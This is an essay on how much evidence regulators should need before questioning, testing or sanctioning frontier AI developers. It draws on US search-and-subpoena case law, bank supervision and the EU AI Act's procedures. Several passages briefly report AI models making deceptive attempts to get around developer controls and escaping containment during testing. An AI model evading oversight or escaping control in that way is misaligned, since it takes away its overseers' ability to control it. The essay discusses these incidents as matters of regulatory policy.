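The Supreme Court had largely given up that position by 1946, when it decided *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling*. The official in charge of federal wage law had demanded records from newspaper publishers to find out whether the law applied to them and whether they were obeying it. The publishers argued that he first had to show that the law applied. The Court disagreed. It required no evidence of a violation, only that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the documents were relevant to it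 and that the demand was not excessive. But the official could not enforce the demand himself. He had to go to a court, where the publishers could object before handing anything over. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he did not want officials issuing such demands without a judge.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain trade practices and later told them to file detailed reports showing that they had complied. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate simply because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. He wrote that "nothing more than official curiosity" would be enough, provided that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

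Those conditions would do little to stop officials from searching an AI company's documents in the hope of finding a violation. A general-purpose model can help with chemistry, fraud or hacking, so an official can call nearly any document about it relevant to safety. Developers would be better protected if the authority published a standard list of questions in advance and sent it to all of them. Officials using such a list can't easily look for something to hold against one company. They could save open-ended follow-up questions for developers whose answers give them a reason to ask.

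### Inspections

An official who wants to enter a building or work inside a company's computer systems needs more than a relevant question. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant, Roland Camara, repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspectors needed a warrant but made it easy to get. Without evidence about his particular home, a judge could approve inspections across a whole area under reasonable standards, which could include the type of building or the time since the last visit.

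The justices reasoned that nobody can see faulty wiring from the street and that the people living with it may not know about it either. The same is true of a dangerous ability that a developer has not thought to test for.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector came to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho, and the owner asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner turned the inspector away and won in court because the inspector had no warrant. But the Supreme Court said the agency could have obtained one by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how workers in different industries were spread across the area.

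For a few industries, the Court does not require a warrant at all. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars for parts. The owner had neither the licence nor the record book that state law required, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because people who enter a closely regulated business know that inspectors will come. It allows such searches only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs surprise inspections to do so. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

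In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend that exception to hotels. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The justices struck the rule down by five votes to four because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority counted only four industries that the Court had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

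If Congress gave an American agency power to inspect AI developers, these cases would limit how the agency used it. A standard questionnaire would be easy to defend. Compulsory testing would probably require a warrant or a chance to object first, and an agency that followed a neutral schedule could expect to get the warrant. Unannounced testing with no judge involved would be much harder to justify, because AI development has no long history of close regulation. However, the *Patel* majority also reasoned that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a government lawyer could argue that a frontier model does.

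### What bank examiners do

Banking is the best working model of inspection without suspicion. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most insured American banks at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The largest banks have examiners on site all year. Examiners review each bank's loans, capital and quality of management and give it a confidential rating from 1 to 5, and even a bank with a good rating is examined again.

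There is some evidence that this attention helps. Supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each district, so a bank can get more attention merely because its neighbours are small. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared such banks with similar ones elsewhere. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. It is less clear whether AI developers would benefit in the same way, because examiners know fairly well what a bad loan looks like, but nobody has an equally settled way to recognise a dangerous model.

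Examinations would also have to be more frequent. If dangers can arise at any time, annual examinations will leave them unnoticed for six months on average, long enough for a developer to release a model and replace it. Quarterly examinations would cut the average to six weeks. Resident inspectors could in principle notice within days, but they create another problem.

Inspectors who share an office with a company's staff may begin to see things as the company does, or may hope to work there one day. Economists call this capture. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) measured how much the choice of inspector matters. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which allows their ratings of the same bank to be compared. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study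 found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks, and linked the gap partly to their concern for the local economy. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might put similar pressure on its inspectors. To counter this, a second team with a different employer could examine the same company from time to time, as happens with the banks.

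Anthropic has tried a voluntary version of resident examination. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. This shows that a frontier developer can give outsiders access before a scandal, and that at least one company thinks the risk to its secrets is acceptable. But Anthropic chose its examiners and decided whether to have any, which a bank cannot do. The developers that most need inspecting may be the least likely to volunteer.

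### Examining the developer

Bank examiners look at the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly want frontier AI law to begin with the company rather than with a model, as most AI laws do. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

They argue, in part, that a company's budget is a steadier guide than a model's training computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, did better at mathematics and coding than many larger models, although it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold that California was then considering. Regulators also have to decide what counts as a new model when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A company could instead report regularly on any major new abilities it has found in anything it is building, however it divides its work into models.

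Other dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to vet an employee who intends sabotage, or use one model to train and monitor others. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely change in that way after leaving the factory, so approving them one at a time makes more sense.

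The paper supports standing oversight of companies but takes no position on how strict the rules should be. The options it mentions range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. It also concedes that a rule covering only big spenders would miss dangerous models from smaller firms if such models became common. An authority that relied on that rule would still need a way to investigate a small developer when it received a specific warning.

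### Europe's first letters

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act does not require officials to suspect a developer of anything before requesting information from it. Its condition for additional information resembles the *Morton Salt* test, except that the information must be necessary, not just relevant.

The AI Office sent its first round of requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. News reports agree that more than 30 companies received letters but differ about their contents. According to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had to describe their safety, security and training practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler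 leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and that more than 30 companies received a separate set of letters about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the figure on 1 September without naming the companies, and that its spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

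The Commission has not announced a breakdown, but its account of the law makes Virkkunen's version more likely. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but only providers of the most advanced models have to deal with risks of large-scale harm. So it would have made little sense to send safety questions to all 30 providers. Mätzler also writes that providers in the top category received additional questions about their extra duties.

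The safety questions covered computer security and the physical protection of models. Virkkunen said officials mainly wanted to know how developers would stop humans, or an AI, from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The round was not quite an inspection without suspicion. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright letters went to developers that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions, so those companies had already given officials a reason to write. The safety letters left out some developers because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The letters also followed a summer of security incidents. (By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about particular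 incidents as well, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.)

Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described a more routine approach. The AI Office could write to every company that had signed its voluntary code of practice and ask each to show how it was keeping its promises. This would reveal gaps before they became normal practice. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where those dialogues are not sufficient.

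Talking to providers before sending a letter takes fewer resources and is friendlier, but if officials send letters only when talks have failed, receiving one becomes a mild accusation. Routine inspection avoids this, which is one of its main advantages. Talks alone have not worked especially well either. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Sending every provider an annual letter while continuing informal talks would avoid both problems.

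### Enough people to read the answers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply that Virkkunen gave before the new powers took effect (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office's remit is also growing, and a European Parliament summary of recent changes to the Act says that the Commission will give the office adequate resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics were still complaining about resources in October.

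A unit of forty people is enough to send letters and check the replies. If each reply takes two expert-weeks to read and check, 30 replies take 60 expert-weeks, or a week and a half of the whole unit's time. Forty would be too few for resident inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so placing six people in each, as METR has at Anthropic, would take 30 to 60 inspectors, not counting any for European or Chinese companies. The EU could charge developers for supervision, as American regulators charge national banks, but that would not immediately increase the number of people who can test a frontier model.

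Officials with a small staff can question every developer but test only some, and the share they pick at random has to be large enough to give each developer a reasonable chance of being tested. If an authority oversees ten developers and tests three at random each year, each developer has about a one-in-three chance of going three years without a test. That may be tolerable for a company with a good record, but random testing at this rate is a poor safeguard on its own.

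Even with enough staff, officials doing routine work can miss an important answer among unimportant ones. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had noticed serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management, but their superiors were slow to force the bank to fix them. AI developers could cause the same problem in good faith by answering a broad question about safety with 400 pages of test results. Christoph worries that the EU will end up with paperwork that satisfies the law but from which officials learn nothing useful about safety.

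Shorter questions with more comparable answers would help. An authority could ask every developer for its three worst test results from the past quarter, what it did about each, and which tests it had planned but not run. Officials could compare ten replies in a day, and a developer that reported no bad results would stand out.

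## The case for acting on reasoned suspicion

When one developer's reply stands out from the others, officials have a specific reason to examine that company more closely. Supporters of reasoned suspicion think an authority should need such a reason before it singles anyone out. An official would have to write down what somebody observed and why it suggests a danger, in enough detail for another person to check.

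The best argument for this standard is that it allows early investigations but makes arbitrary ones difficult. Officials can act on a real warning before anyone is hurt, but they have to cite facts about the model, and a grudge against the company is hard to present as one. Suppose testers find that a model can write working attacks on the software that runs water plants, and that its safeguards block only half the requests for them. Most people would want someone to investigate, even though nobody has been hurt and the developer may have broken no law.

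Acting on reasoned suspicion also makes better use of a small staff. Suppose two of 20 models are dangerous and an authority can test five. If it picks at random, it will find an average of 0.5 dangerous models. If it instead tests five models it has been warned about, and only one of them is dangerous, it will find one. That is twice as many as random testing would find, even though four of the five warnings were wrong.

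### Acting before the science is settled

European regulators have used a similar idea, the precautionary principle, for decades. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU's treaties base its environmental policy on the principle. In 2000 the European Commission argued that the principle also covers human, animal and plant health, wherever a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". The AI Act uses similar wording.

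In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, David Gee argues that timely policy can rest on weaker evidence than a scientific finding of cause and effect, and that the right strength of evidence varies from case to case. Regulators acted promptly on a hormone drug, a plastics ingredient and a pesticide after only four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of damaged fertility. Those victims had already been harmed, whereas a failed safety test on an AI model could provide equally specific evidence before anyone is hurt.

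The science-policy scholar Charles Weiss tried to make precaution more exact by matching degrees of scientific certainty to legal standards of proof, and both to the measures that each could justify (Weiss, 2003, *Scientific Uncertainty and Science-Based Precaution*). On a scale like that, regulators have more choices than acting or waiting. For example, a plausible worry might justify closer monitoring, while a ban would need evidence nearer to proof.

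A scale of this kind would be useful for AI because engineers and lawyers describe the same evidence in different words. An engineer might call an ability plausible but not yet demonstrated, and a lawyer would want to know whether that amounts to reasonable suspicion. But two officials could agree that it does and still disagree about whether reasonable suspicion is enough to demand a company's source code, because they weigh the consequences of error differently.

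Precautionary measures have also never had a settled standard of proof. *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, a paper on international trade law, attributes this to the incomplete science behind every such measure. The drafters of the AI Act therefore had no established test to copy.

### How a suspicion reaches the AI Office

The AI Act comes closest to reasoned suspicion in its rules for the scientific panel of 60 experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can also send one if it suspects a model is capable enough for the Act's top category. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to put the model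 in that category, which gives its developer extra duties.

An alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts. American courts have required much the same of police officers since *Terry*. Unlike the officer in that case, who had to decide alone, the panel has to vote.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. The two-week period begins only when the alert is complete, and the office can restart it by asking for more information.

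The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Under Article 90 itself, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. That discretion makes sense for an office that cannot take on every case. It makes less sense that the AI Office can close an alert without explanation. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but has no similar requirement for alerts. Experts have to write out their suspicions in detail, so they should receive a written answer.

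### Testing a model without an alert

The AI Office doesn't need an alert before it tests a model. The European Commission's text of Article 92 lets the office compel an evaluation for two purposes, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The first is to check compliance when the information it has already gathered is "insufficient". The second is to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, "in particular following a qualified alert". The words "in particular" make an alert the expected starting point but not a requirement.

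Neither route expressly requires suspicion. Under the first, a developer could face an evaluation because its paperwork was inadequate, even if no official thought that it had broken the law or that its model was dangerous. Similarly, according to Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that do not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. That is a good reason to ask non-signatories such as Meta more questions, but refusing to sign is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

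Advocates of reasoned suspicion would want a stricter rule here, at least for evaluations that include the weights or source code. The law provides some protection, since a request for access must state its "purpose and reasons". Under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Officials who took these conditions seriously would come close to reasoned suspicion in practice. For example, they could ask a developer to explain why its documents described no tests for help with cyberattacks, although a public benchmark ranked its model among the best at finding software flaws.

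### Restrictions and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". A leaked memo could not meet this condition by itself, however alarming, because the concern must come from an evaluation.

The same article lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power does not require a "serious and substantiated concern", only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", which is the general condition for the whole article. Read literally, the article requires stronger grounds for requesting a safeguard than for taking the model off the market. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires harsh measures to be proportionate, but the drafters should have settled the matter in the text.

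A case can also end by agreement. If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This lets officials fix a problem they suspect but could not prove.

Regulation 2026/1755 allows an interim order only where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and "a prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning an apparent breach.

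Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers for conduct such as refusing access to a model. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. An information request or an invitation to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The procedural rules limit the developer's written defence to 50 pages, but they don't specify how certain the Commission must be before it imposes a fine.

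### The EU's wording beside the legal scale

The table sets these phrases beside the American standards of proof. The matches are approximate, since the drafters were not working from American law.

| Step | Operative words | Closest American standard |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | "reason to suspect" | Reasonable suspicion |
| Compelled evaluation | information "insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks | None |
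| Interim order | "prima facie finding of an infringement" | Perhaps probable cause |
| Measures to reduce a risk | "serious and substantiated concern" | Probable cause or higher |
| Withdrawal | "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Fine | No degree of certainty in the procedural rules | None |

Only the alert matches closely, and an alert by itself has no effect on a developer. The Act is much vaguer about the steps that burden a developer more. The phrases also apply to different things, since an alert concerns a risk and an interim order concerns a breach of the law.

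Even "reason to suspect" is hard to convert into a probability, because a risk is already a probability. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. This is about the level American judges associate with reasonable suspicion. Suppose also that, if the model has this ability, there is a 2% chance that somebody will use it to cause a $10 billion disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 0.6%, just below the 0.67% that would justify a $20 million evaluation in the earlier worked example, so in this case reasonable suspicion and the cost calculation set nearly the same threshold.

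They would not agree if the ability were harder to misuse. If the ability carried a 0.1% chance of disaster instead of 2%, the overall chance would fall to 0.03%, and the evaluation would cost far more than it was worth. The panel would still have just as much reason to suspect that the model had the ability. An alert should therefore include a rough estimate of how likely the ability is to cause harm, as well as the evidence that the model has it.

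### Incident reports

Much of the evidence for a reasoned suspicion will come from reports that developers must make by law. Kodama and Chen of METR compared the reporting rules in January 2026.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
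| EU code of practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's law, amended later in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the EU code, a developer must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events, which is the kind of detail the panel would need for an alert.

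Most of these duties begin after something has gone wrong. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with only a suspicion does not yet have to report it. The state also treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious theft within five days even if nobody has been hurt. The EU approach is better for early investigation because most of the harm from stolen weights could come months later.

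California counts a model's deceptive attempts to get around its developer's controls as reportable incidents, unless they occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This exception avoids giving developers a reason to run easier tests. However, the results of hard tests are among the earliest signs of danger, and the state may not learn of them from incident reports. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which may include some of these results.

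### Employees who have a suspicion

An employee can warn an authority before an incident occurs. SB 53 protects California staff who work on risk if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. For an anonymous report inside a large company, belief "in good faith" is enough, and the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. A lower standard for internal reports is sensible because they place little burden on the company and may lead it to fix the problem.

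Developers that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, provided those people have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity". This standard covers only whether the information is true, while California's also covers how dangerous the situation is. An engineer who passes on a genuine test result could therefore rely on the EU promise without judging how much danger the result shows. That seems the better rule, since assessing the danger is the authority's job and the engineer may have seen only part of the evidence.

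These standards protect the person who speaks up, but they don't establish how an authority should respond. An employee who deserves protection may still be wrong about the model, so an official would have to check the report for specific facts.

### No settled meaning for a model

Since *Terry*, American police have had more than half a century of court decisions on what counts as reasonable suspicion, but judges still attach very different percentages to the phrase. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a survey in which judges' answers did not differ significantly with length of service, so experience alone may not lead people to agree.

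The scientific panel has no such history. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated power company in three of ten attempts, using tools that its testers supplied. One expert could reasonably suspect a danger to real power companies, while another could reasonably object that real networks have staff who would notice and that the tools carried out most of the attack. Nothing in Article 90 would settle the argument.

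Developers' reports may not settle it either. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still partly define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. One company might report finding no dangerous ability after a month of serious effort, and another might report the same after two days. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose them but could still make them as they liked. This would help the panel, because an early end to testing could be a specific reason for suspicion.

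The AI Office could also publish short hypothetical cases with its view of each. For example, an anonymous post claiming that a model is terrifying would not be enough, but it probably would be if it included a log of behaviour that panel members could reproduce. A dozen such cases would show developers what to expect and give the panel a starting point, though some disagreement would remain.

### Thirty-one votes

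A majority of all the members is harder to get than a majority of those who vote. If 40 of the 60 experts take part, an alert needs the support of 31 of them, or 78%. The experts also come from different fields. Ten specialists in computer security who agreed a model was dangerous would need to persuade 21 colleagues, many of whom might know more about auditing or the social effects of technology than about security. The regulation allows the panel to adopt a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This would be much faster if silence counted towards the 31.

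Confidential evidence makes the vote more awkward. The expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to get information from a developer if a third of the members back the request. But only that expert and up to two contributors may see what the developer sends, so the other 57 members would be voting on evidence they had not seen.

It would also take time. If the AI Office spent two weeks on the panel's request, the developer took three weeks to reply, the panel needed two weeks to write and approve an alert, and the office used its full two weeks to respond, nine weeks would pass before anyone tested the model. An expert who spots a danger and decides to prepare an alert would apparently also go unpaid, because the regulation provides for paying experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

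In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the expert panel's alerts for the year before the Commission's full powers took effect in August 2026. But the experts were not appointed until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of those 12 months there was no panel to send an alert.

By late November 2026 there was still no public sign of an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work since October without mentioning any alert. The panel might have issued one privately, since the rules on what it must publish do not mention alerts.

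The AI Office can act without an alert, so the slow procedure matters less than it seems. An expert with an urgent worry could tell the office, which could begin an evaluation after consulting the member states' board. The panel would then be most useful when the office was reluctant to act, since officials would find it hard to ignore a formal warning from 31 experts. The vote could be slow and still serve this purpose, but the experts would need to be paid for it.

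### Suspicion and publicity

The panel has already helped with an investigation by contributing questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped control. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

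A break-in at another organisation is a specific fact and a good reason to ask questions, but it also tends to make the news. If officials investigate mainly what they read about, companies that disclose their failures will get more attention than companies that hide them, and officials may never question a developer whose model escaped without anyone outside noticing. The code's reporting rules reduce this problem for incidents that cause serious harm, but they do less for near misses, which might be just as informative.

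An alert may include information that panel members gathered on their own initiative. For example, they can test a released model through the same interface that customers use, but they cannot test a model this way if the developer uses it only internally.

A better remedy is to treat an incident at one company as a reason to question all of them. If one developer's model has escaped from a test environment, officials have grounds to suspect that others could too, and can ask every frontier developer whether any of its models has done so. A company with nothing to report could answer in a page. A company that gave a false answer would risk a fine, and if the truth came out later, officials would have a specific reason to test its models.

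## The case for demanding substantial evidence first

Some critics think officials should need much more than a specific reason to test a developer's models. They want solid evidence of danger, or at least a failed attempt to get answers by gentler means. They argue that giving officials access to a model puts valuable secrets at risk, and they fear that if investigations are easy to open, officials will use them against people they dislike. Many also object to basing policy on harm that nobody has seen yet. People often combine these arguments, but each supports a different rule, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

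### Secrets that a developer cannot get back

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. An authority that tests models from several rival developers may also hold secrets from all of them, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, made this case in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), its comments on the European Commission's draft procedural rules. It called the access in the draft "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate" and wanted officials to treat model access as a last resort. They would begin with documents and, if those were insufficient, would normally test the model through the interface that customers' software uses before seeking its weights and source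 code.

The association also wanted to stop the Commission from switching off a developer's logs, because companies use logs to detect break-ins and to comply with other laws. It worried that an outside expert who evaluated several competing developers might accidentally leak one company's secrets to another.

A last-resort rule sets the order of the steps but doesn't require strong evidence. Officials could get access to the weights without any suspicion if the documents and first tests left important questions open. Even with a strong suspicion, they would have to spend weeks on letters first. That delay might not matter for a model that has been on sale for a year, but it could matter a great deal for one due for release next week.

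CCIA Europe mainly wanted the Commission to drop its power to issue interim orders, arguing that the AI Act grants this power only over AI systems and not over the models inside them. If the Commission kept the power, CCIA Europe wanted developers to have a right to be heard and orders to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. There is good reason for a strict standard, since taking a model off the market can also break the products that other companies have built on it.

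But "direct and immediate" would exclude much of what worries officials. A model that explains how to make a dangerous virus does harm only through somebody who follows the instructions, perhaps a year later. If the developer is about to publish the weights, officials have to decide before then. It would be better to ask whether officials are about to lose the chance to prevent the harm.

### What the industry won

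The draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings, according to law firm CMS's summary, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final regulation, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, gives them at least 21 days. The table compares CCIA Europe's main requests with the final text.

| Request | Final regulation |
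|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
| A way to exceed the 50-page limit on answers | None, though annexes of evidence do not count |
| No interim orders, or only for a "direct and immediate" risk | Power kept, without that phrase |
| A right to be heard before an interim order | Not in the text |
| Model access only as a last resort | Not in the text; access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
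| No power to switch off logging | Power kept, "to the extent necessary" |
| A formal way to object to an outside expert | Developers may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Compulsory security protocols for experts | Commission must assess them; experts must commit to maintaining them |
| No experts taken directly from the scientific panel | Power kept |

Developers gained some time to defend themselves and some say over who tests their models, but the Commission kept almost all of its powers. Developers' right to object to an expert is weak, because the Commission may dismiss the expert based on a developer's observations only if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. By contrast, the regulation sets no required degree of certainty for giving that expert the model's weights.

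How much this matters depends on where the testing happens. In the worked example, a 2% chance of a leak raised the threshold for an evaluation to a 4% chance of disaster. If testing on the developer's own machines cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the threshold would be only 0.83%. The intrusion argument is therefore a good reason to require strong evidence before copies of the weights leave the developer's premises, but a much weaker reason to require it before officials test the model on site.

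A similar solution could work for logging. A developer that can read the logs learns which dangers the testers looked for and could train the model to pass the same tests next time. A third party could keep the logs sealed and open them only if somebody suspected a theft.

### Investigations as punishment

Officials can also use an investigation to hurt someone they dislike. A recent American case shows how this can happen, although the target was a media group rather than an AI developer.

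In November 2023 Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the press, reported that advertisements on the social network X were appearing beside antisemitic posts and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. X sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded documents from the nonprofit, but federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then sent its own demand on 20 May 2025. The 16-page document covered 20 categories of information, including the group's budgets and its methods for evaluating news sources. The law required the FTC to state what conduct it was investigating and which rule that conduct might have broken, but the FTC stated neither in the demand.

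The FTC's demand harmed Media Matters before anyone tried to enforce it. Staff swore that some partner organisations had stopped talking to them, and that the group had held back from reporting on the FTC and was struggling to keep employees. A federal judge blocked the demand on 15 August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

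The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington to lift the block on its demand while it appealed. In October, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of the three judges refused. They cited the two years of lawsuits and demands that preceded this demand, its breadth and lack of explanation, and the views of the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Shortly before his appointment, Ferguson had said the agency should take "investigative steps" because progressives "fighting disinformation" would not give up. He had since hired people who had publicly insulted Media Matters.

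The majority began by presuming that agencies act in good faith, called the facts "unique" and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Walker, dissenting, wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain media outlets, and that its demand to Media Matters was one of 17 it had sent for that purpose.

The appeals court heard arguments on 13 April 2026 but never decided who was right. The FTC withdrew the demand a week later. It had just settled related claims against major advertising businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters* reports that Media Matters told the court the FTC "appears to be strategically seeking to avoid an adverse decision".

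The two sides settled on 4 May, and the FTC pledged not to issue a comparable demand, according to *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* by the lawyer Bensur (2026). The court dismissed the appeal the same day. The court may still have to address some of the same issues in a related case from the news-rating company NewsGuard, which it heard in October (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

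### How far courts can stop abuse

Media Matters won, but it had to wait 12 weeks for the first ruling. The evidence it needed was also unusually good, because most officials who want to punish a critic would not announce that motive. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, calls it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

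Going to court early has since become easier for some targets. In April 2026 the Supreme Court considered a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general for the names of donors to First Choice, a religious nonprofit that advises pregnant women. The justices agreed unanimously that First Choice could sue before any court had enforced the subpoena, because the demand itself would put donors off (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). They did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

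Both cases rest on the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. An AI company investigated after criticising the president could make a similar claim, but that would be harder for a company that had said nothing and whose rival had friends in government. Judges might also think that requesting a model's test results harms free speech less than demanding a reporter's notes.

A high evidence threshold would make it harder for officials to open an investigation for bad reasons. But a hostile official could probably find some worrying evidence about any general-purpose model. Requiring written reasons and a standard list of questions seems more useful.

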